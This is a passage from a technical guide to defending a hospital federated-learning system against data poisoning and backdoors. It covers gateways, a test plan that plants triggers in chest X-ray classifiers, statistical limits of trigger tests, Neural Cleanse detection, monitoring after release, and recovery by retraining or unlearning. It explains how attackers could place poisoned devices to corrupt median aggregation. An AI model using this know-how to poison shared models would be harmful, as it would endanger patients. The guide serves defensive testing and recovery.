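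A gateway can collect the updates from a ward or a home, combine them and send one result to the central server. Zhao and colleagues describe intermediate layers like this as a way to reduce communication bottlenecks and energy use. For 50 bedside monitors with updates of 400 kB each, traffic to the central server falls from 20 MB to 400 kB per round. The gateway also has enough computing power to filter and clip updates, and to protect the combined result with methods that the monitors can't run.

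In return, the hospital has to trust the gateway. The gateway can read all updates from the ward unless the monitors mask them, and in a system like MedGuard-FL it processes the patients' readings. It can also replace the average it sends to the central server, which can't use the monitors' signatures to check an average. An intruder in one gateway therefore has the influence of 50 monitors. The gateway needs secure boot, attestation and a locked cabinet, and the server should clip the gateway's result and cap its weight.

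Filtering in layers can also make a federation easier to corrupt. Suppose 20 gateways each take the median of the updates from 50 monitors, and the server takes the median of the 20 results. An attacker who controls 25 monitors behind each of ten gateways can corrupt ten results, and with them the final median. This takes 250 of the 1,000 monitors, compared with 500 if the server took one median of all the updates. An attacker could also corrupt the final median by breaking into ten of the gateways.

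*Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* studies poisoned labels in a layered system. The location of malicious devices matters as much as their number, so tests should include both attacks from devices concentrated in a few wards and attacks from devices spread across all of them.

| Safeguard | Microcontroller | Phone | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
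| Local training | Very small models, otherwise none | Yes, with a generous deadline | Yes, also for devices behind it |
| Secure boot and attestation | If the chip can protect a key | Through the operating system | Yes, in a locked cabinet |
| Identity limit | One key per device, linked to an owner | One active phone per account | Registration by the hospital or installer |
| Compressed updates | Usually necessary | Useful | Optional |
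| Masking | With few partners | Yes | Yes |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | Small models, on Wi-Fi | Yes |
| Proof of update length | No | Small models, on Wi-Fi | Yes, if time allows |
| Clipping | Gateway or server does it | Server does it, or the phone proves the length | Clips its devices; the server clips its result |

### A heart-monitoring patch

Suppose 5,000 patients wear a patch that records their heartbeat and warns them of dangerous rhythms. The patch has 256 kB of memory and connects to an app on the patient's phone. Its model has 100,000 parameters, which take up 100 kB at 8 bits each, so the patch can probably run the model but can't train it.

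The phone does the training instead. At 250 readings per second and two bytes per reading, a full day of data is 43 MB and would take 23 minutes to send over a 250 kbit/s radio. The patch could send 200 ten-second excerpts, which total 1 MB and take 32 seconds. It encrypts and signs them so that nobody between the patch and the phone can read or replace them.

When the clinic hands out a patch, it links the patch's key to the patient's account and deactivates any earlier patch. The patch proves its software version to the clinic's server through the phone. The app trains at night while the phone charges, using diagnoses that a cardiologist has confirmed. The server draws 1,000 accounts per round.

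Unlike the patch, the phone is powerful enough to prove that its update is short enough. If the computing time and data transfer that Ma and colleagues measured for Armadillo grow in proportion to the model's size, each phone would need about a minute and a half of computing and send 4 MB over Wi-Fi. The proof would let the company use secure aggregation and still limit each patient's influence. The server can also retrain the combined model on a small set of checked recordings.

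The patient now has to trust the phone with the heart recordings. An infected phone can also ignore the recordings and send any update within the length limit. The patch's signature doesn't prevent this because nobody checks which data the update came from. Attesting the app makes such an attack harder. If a patient's phone is too old to pass attestation, the clinic could lend them a small plug-in gateway to use at home.

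The company signs each new model, and the patch rejects any model without a valid signature, so an infected phone can't install its own. If the phone is off or out of range, the patch keeps using the last model it accepted and sounds the alarm itself.

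## Testing for poisoning and recovering from it

The ten hospitals can test their safeguards by attacking a copy of their own federation. Published attack success rates are a poor substitute because many rest on assumptions that don't fit a federation of ten hospitals. Chen and colleagues advise operators to measure the risk with their own participants, selection rules and types of data.

### A test plan for ten hospitals

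1. The hospitals write down which attackers they plan for. At a minimum, these are an intruder who controls one hospital's updates in every round and an insider who can change labels but not updates.
2. Testers simulate ten participants with the real image counts, scanners and patient groups. If the images can't leave the hospitals, each hospital runs its own part of the simulation, and nobody installs the resulting models in a clinic.
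3. They train without an attack, once with plain averaging and once with the chosen safeguards. The difference in accuracy is the price of the safeguards.
4. They repeat both runs with an untargeted attack and with a backdoor. At least one attack should exploit the known weaknesses of the chosen filter.
5. They test every resulting model at all ten hospitals and separately for each patient group.

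The attacker's location matters, so the testers should place the attacker once at the children's hospital and once at a general hospital. Together with the attack-free runs, that makes ten conditions. Results also vary by chance because training starts from random values. *Explainability Matters* (2021), which planted backdoors in a chest X-ray classifier for 14 diseases, repeated the training with four random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. Running each of the ten conditions four times would produce 40 trained models.

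The same study calculated the attack success rate at two thresholds, counting a disease as detected when its predicted probability was above 0.6 or above 0.9. The two rates can differ a lot, so before testing, the hospitals should set the threshold that doctors will use.

Dao and colleagues offer a usable template for timing an attack. They let the model finish learning its main task, attack it for 300 rounds, and then continue honest training for another 300 rounds to see whether the backdoor fades. The attacker poisons 20 of the 64 images in each training batch.

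They also found mistakes in published attack code that a hospital could easily repeat. Most attacks add the trigger after the software has normalised the image, although a real trigger would be in the image from the start. One attack became much weaker once the researchers corrected the range of its pixel values. Another used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it. The testers should add the bright square to the original X-ray, process it like any other image, and test the backdoor on different patients from those used to train it.

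### What to measure

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Worst-site accuracy is the lowest clean accuracy at any hospital. If nine hospitals reach 95% and one reaches 75%, the average is 93%, but the worst-site accuracy is 75%.

The lowest of ten hospitals' accuracy scores is partly due to chance. If the true accuracy is 90% at every hospital and each tests 100 images, the lowest score will typically be about 85%. A low score on a small test set is a reason to test more images before concluding that the model is at fault.

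The attack success rate also needs to be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model, which may give the attacker's answer when the trigger covers part of the lung. If the unpoisoned model does so for 8% of the images and the attacked model for 12%, the attack accounts for only four of the 12 percentage points.

The hospitals should report the mean success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, as Chen and colleagues do, together with its spread. For $m$ final rounds out of $T$, with a success rate of $a_t$ in round $t$, these are

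$$\bar a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} a_t, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}(a_t-\bar a)^2}$$

The paper's formula sums one more round than it divides by, so a constant rate of 100% over 100 rounds would come out as 110%. The paper also calls the spread a variance, although it is a standard deviation.

Two invented runs of 100 rounds show why the last value misleads. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

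| Round | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 90 | 20 | 24 |
| Run B | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 20 | 75 | 19 |

Judged by round 100 alone, the defence in run A failed and the one in run B worked. The means suggest the opposite.

The mean across ten models is the right measure for choosing a defence, but the hospitals will install a single model. If they install the one from round 100 of run A, its attack success rate is 90%. They therefore also have to test the exact file they intend to release.

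### What 300 images can prove

Suppose the testers add the square to 300 X-rays that the classifier correctly reads as pneumonia, and it still reads all 300 correctly. If the trigger's true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The success rate is therefore probably below 1%, though a backdoor with a rate of exactly 1% would pass such a test about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of images gives nearly the same limit, except in very small tests.

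| Images with the trigger, none misread | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the classifier misreads three of the 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%. If only ten of the 300 images show infants, the limit for infants is 26%, so a backdoor that affects only them could easily go unnoticed. The calculation also assumes the images are independent, but 300 X-rays from 60 patients provide less evidence than 300 from different people.

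The result gives no information about other triggers. Even a black-and-white square of five by five pixels in one of an image's four corners has about 134 million versions. Nobody can test them all, or every pacemaker, skin marker and scanner artefact that could act as a trigger.

Testing the same trigger on more images doesn't help much with this problem. If a backdoor works 60% of the time, five images with the right trigger have a 99% chance of revealing it. For a first search, testers would therefore do better to try 60 plausible triggers on five images each than one trigger on 300 images. They can keep the larger test for the triggers an attacker is most likely to use.

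Testing many triggers weakens the combined claim. With a separate 95% limit for each of 20 triggers, the chance that at least one limit is too low can reach 64%. To be 95% sure of all 20 limits, the testers would have to raise each from 1% to about 2%.

### Searching a model for hidden triggers

Some methods look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The best known is Neural Cleanse, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer for images of every other class. It then checks whether one of these changes is much smaller than the rest, which would suggest a backdoor, because a backdoor lets a small change produce the attacker's answer.

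To judge "much smaller", the method divides each change's distance from the median size by a typical distance:

$$\text{anomaly index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the size of the change for answer $i$, and MAD is the median distance of the changes from their median. By a common rule, an index above 2 is suspicious. Suppose a tissue classifier has nine classes, and the search finds changes of 12, 40, 43, 45, 47, 48, 50, 52 and 55 pixels. The median is 47 and the MAD is 4, so the 12-pixel change has an index of 5.9, while no other index exceeds 1.4.

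This rule cannot work for the ten hospitals' classifier because it has only two classes. Two different sizes are always equally far from their median, so both get an index of 0.67 and the rule never flags either class. The hospitals would have to compare the sizes with those found in models they know to be clean.

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that a detection method achieved an AUC above 0.8 for ordinary backdoors in every setting, with perfect separation for one type of network, though the usual threshold of 2 sometimes caused very high false-positive rates. For backdoors designed to appear only after the model is compressed, the AUC exceeded 0.7 in only 7 of 36 settings, and the method failed to identify the output the attacker had chosen. A company whose heart patch runs an 8-bit model should therefore test the compressed version.

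False alarms occur when the search finds a normal feature of a class instead of a planted trigger. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search on an unpoisoned class of photographs found a pattern that looked like an aeroplane and made the model answer "airplane". On chest X-rays, the search could find something that looks like a pneumonia shadow, which would show only that the classifier has learned to recognise pneumonia. According to the same paper, the search can also get stuck and miss simple patches, the kind of trigger it was designed to find. The paper proposes a calibrated version to fix both problems.

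*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, reports that searching for a trigger can take several days and becomes less reliable as triggers get larger. It also warns that the recovered trigger may differ from the real one, and that retraining the model to ignore the recovered trigger then removes much less of the backdoor.

These findings come from general images, so they can't be used to determine a miss rate for medical models. The hospitals can measure one with little extra work because they already have clean and backdoored versions of their own classifier from their test plan.

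Anyone searching models for poisoning should expect most alarms to be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are poisoned, and a search catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of clean models. It would raise 107 alarms, of which 8 would be real. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a model, and the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Monitoring after release

Abtahi and colleagues propose running several independent models on the same cases and watching where they disagree. Some disagreement is normal, and the researchers note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. Each hospital would first record its usual disagreement rate and then look for patterns that suggest poisoning, such as disagreements that suddenly increase in one patient group, cluster in time, or concentrate on one diagnosis.

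The comparison should include models from other suppliers as well as the last two versions of the shared model, because a backdoor inherited from the starting model would be in all of the older versions. If all current models agree but differ from the older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one supplier's model differs from the rest, that model needs checking.

Abtahi and colleagues call the system a concept and have not tested it. They don't know how many false alarms it would raise, but a rough calculation suggests there could be enough to matter. If a hospital X-rays 50 infants a month and the models normally disagree on 4% of them, it will see an average of two disagreements a month. If six or more disagreements triggered an alarm, chance alone would set it off in about 1.4% of months. A hospital that watched 20 groups of this size would get three or four false alarms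 a year.

If missed cases rise at all ten hospitals after they install a new version, the model is the likely cause. A rise at one hospital more often comes from a new scanner or different patients, though a backdoor triggered only by that hospital's scanner would look the same. Running the previous version on the same images helps distinguish these causes. If both versions fail, the images have probably changed, but if only the new one fails, the new model is suspect.

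Tracing an error later requires logs. For each result, a hospital can store the time, the scanner, a hash of the model file, the model's answer and a code for the patient. The code should be a hash of the patient number made with a secret key, because otherwise anyone could hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and look for matches.

The key and the detailed log stay at the hospital. The federation receives only monthly counts, with small groups merged so that a count of one doesn't identify a patient. For each round, the server logs which hospitals took part, the hash of every update it received, the filter's decision and the hash of the resulting model.

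### What to do when the model is poisoned

1. Whoever holds the right to stop training does so and suspends the suspected hospital. All ten hospitals preserve their logs, saved models and updates.
2. On the same day, the federation tells clinicians which version is in doubt, when they began using it, and whether to use an older version or read the X-rays unaided. The legal reporting deadlines run at the same time.
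3. The hospitals reinstall the last model they trust.
4. The remaining nine retrain the model or remove the excluded hospital's influence from it.
5. They repeat the acceptance tests before releasing the new model. Meanwhile, doctors use the logs to find patients whom the poisoned version declared healthy and read those X-rays again, starting with the patients most at risk.

Returning to an old model is quick, but it works only if the hospitals know when the attack began. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that whoever runs the server usually doesn't know in which round it began. A hacked hospital's access logs may narrow it down, though an intruder who stayed for eleven months could have poisoned every model from that period. Saving the model after every round is a precaution that takes little storage. A classifier with 11 million parameters takes up 44 megabytes, so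 1,000 rounds need 44 gigabytes.

Deleting the attacker's updates from the final sum leaves some of the attack's effect in the model, because the nine honest hospitals computed their later updates from models that the attacker had already changed. Only a new training run without the attacker removes this indirect effect completely.

### Retraining with fewer rounds

FedRecover reduces the work of such a run. The server keeps every model and every hospital's update from the original training. After excluding the attacker, it starts again from a fresh model but estimates most of the honest updates instead of asking for them:

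$$\hat g = g_{\text{old}} + H\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $g_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient that a hospital sent for the old model $w_{\text{old}}$, and $H$ is an estimate of how the gradient changes with the model. Suppose a parameter was 0.50 in the old model and is 0.40 in the new one. If the hospital's old gradient was 0.20 and $H$ is 1.5, the estimated gradient for the new model is 0.20 + 1.5 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.05.

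Estimation errors add up, so the hospitals compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that and the last five. They also compute one whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires about 220 real updates from each hospital, which explains most of the 88% saving in the paper's main example. Over only 100 rounds, it would require about 32 and save roughly two thirds.

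In that example, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor with a 100% success rate in a digit classifier. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced that rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%. Recovery also worked when the server missed some of the attackers, although plain averaging did worse once the server missed 40% or more of them. Using only the stored updates produced models little better than guessing.

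Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on images of digits and clothing, purchase records, and movement data from the phones of 30 people, but not on medical images. Chen and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which it did worse on the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs. FedRecover also needs each hospital's individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Storing these updates for 1,000 rounds takes another 440 gigabytes for ten hospitals, and anyone who later breaks into the server could search the complete archive for patient data.

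Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data is simpler. In the same study, it took about 1,000 clean digit images to match FedRecover, and accuracy fell when their mix of classes differed from that of the training data. The hospitals' 2,000 checked X-rays therefore need to reflect the patients of all ten sites.

### Approximate removal

Other methods, known as federated unlearning, change the finished model so that it resembles one trained without a particular hospital. One purpose is to honour the right to be forgotten under privacy law. Chen and Shu (2026) point out in *Lethe* that almost all such methods were designed and tested on ordinary photographs. They compared twelve of them with full retraining on 16 medical datasets. The figures below are for blood cell images divided among 20 simulated hospitals, one of which leaves. An AUC of 0.5 means that an attacker can't tell whether the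 model was trained on the removed images.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy for remaining hospitals | Membership attack, AUC | Speed compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains again without the hospital | 60.4% | – | 1 |
| FedEraser | Replays and corrects stored updates | 65.1% | 0.557 | 0.6 |
| FedRecovery | Subtracts stored contributions, adds noise | 61.5% | 0.572 | 15 |
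| FedQUIT | Imitates a model that lacks the removed answers | 61.4% | 0.455 | 25 |
| FedCARE | Raises the error on removed data, protects the rest | 56.3% | 0.461 | 30 |
| FedDNI | Adds noise aimed at the removed data | 66.5% | 0.546 | 107 |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the error on removed data without protection | 7.3% | – | 22 |

The speeds cover only the removal step. FedEraser was slower than retraining here, and gradient ascent destroyed the model. Chen and Shu count FedQUIT's score of 0.455 as a match with full retraining and FedDNI's 0.546 as a leak. But both scores are about equally far from 0.5, and an attacker could raise FedQUIT's to 0.545 by reversing the guesses.

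A drop in accuracy on the removed hospital's images is a poor test of removal. For a model trained to outline polyps, full retraining without one hospital's data hardly changed performance on that hospital's images, because the model had learned the same task from the other hospitals' data. After FedRecovery, however, membership in the training data could still be detected with an AUC of up to 0.80.

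The more important test for poisoning is whether the backdoor is gone. Chen and Shu found that removed backdoors did not return with further training. *FedCARE* (2026) reports that its method reduced a backdoor's success rate to 0% and kept accuracy at 79.4%, while two other methods left the success rate above 25%. But in Chen and Shu's independent test on colon tissue, FedCARE reduced accuracy to 21.5%, while full retraining reached 55.3%. FedCARE did well when the participants' data were more alike, so a hospital federation shouldn't rely on the original figures.

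*Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a backdoor to test whether a participant's influence has been removed from a model. The researchers plant a trigger through one participant, apply the removal method, and compare the model's response to the trigger with that of a fully retrained model. The ten hospitals could run this test in their simulation. It would show whether the method removes a known trigger, but a real attacker's trigger may be harder to remove.

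Chen and Shu recommend lightweight removal for easy cases and full retraining for hard ones, such as a hospital that is the only source of one class. Their evidence for treating that case as hard is mixed. On the blood cell data, six of the seven methods they list for it stayed within three percentage points of the accuracy of full retraining. However, accuracy doesn't measure how completely a method removed the hospital's influence.

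Some methods also need the removed hospital's data or run on its machine. That may be fine when a hospital leaves on good terms, but not when an intruder controls the machine.

| Method | Work for the hospitals | Main requirement | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an old model | Reinstalling it | A model saved before the attack | When the attack began |
| Full retraining | Every round again | A clean starting model | Attackers nobody has found |
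| FedRecover | A tenth to a third of the rounds | All individual updates | Accuracy on complex images |
| Approximate removal | Usually a few rounds | Stored updates or suitable data | Whether an unknown backdoor survives |
| Fine-tuning | Checking labels | Clean images from all patient groups | Whether an unknown backdoor survives |

For ten hospitals, full retraining should be the default. If a round takes 20 minutes, 200 rounds take less than three days, and doctors can use an older model or none in the meantime. Approximate removal makes more sense for thousands of phones, or as a stopgap. If the children's hospital is excluded, the new model may be unsafe for infants until the hospital has cleaned its data and rejoined.

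### Acceptance checklist

No regulator has set pass marks for these tests. The pass marks below are starting points for the pneumonia classifier, and the hospitals should agree on their own before they see any results.

| Check | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|
| Threat model | All ten hospitals have signed it, and it covers a hacked hospital in every round |
| Simulation | Real site sizes and data differences, four runs per condition, one attack designed against the chosen filter |
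| Price of the safeguards | No hospital or patient group loses more than two percentage points of accuracy |
| Worst-site accuracy | Within five points of the average, or a doctor has explained and accepted the gap |
| Backdoors in the simulation | Mean success rate over the last tenth of rounds at most five points above the clean model's, with the spread reported |
| Exact file for release | No change of answer with 60 triggers on five images each, or with the likeliest triggers on 300 each |
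| Compressed version, if any | Passes the same tests as the full model |
| Trigger search | Miss and false-alarm rates measured on the hospitals' own models |
| Logs | Within a day, each hospital can list every patient whose result came from a given version |
| Rollback drill | All ten hospitals return to the previous version within 24 hours |
| Recovery plan | Measured time for full retraining without any one hospital |
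| Authority | A named person at each hospital can stop training, and someone outside the development team has approved the release |
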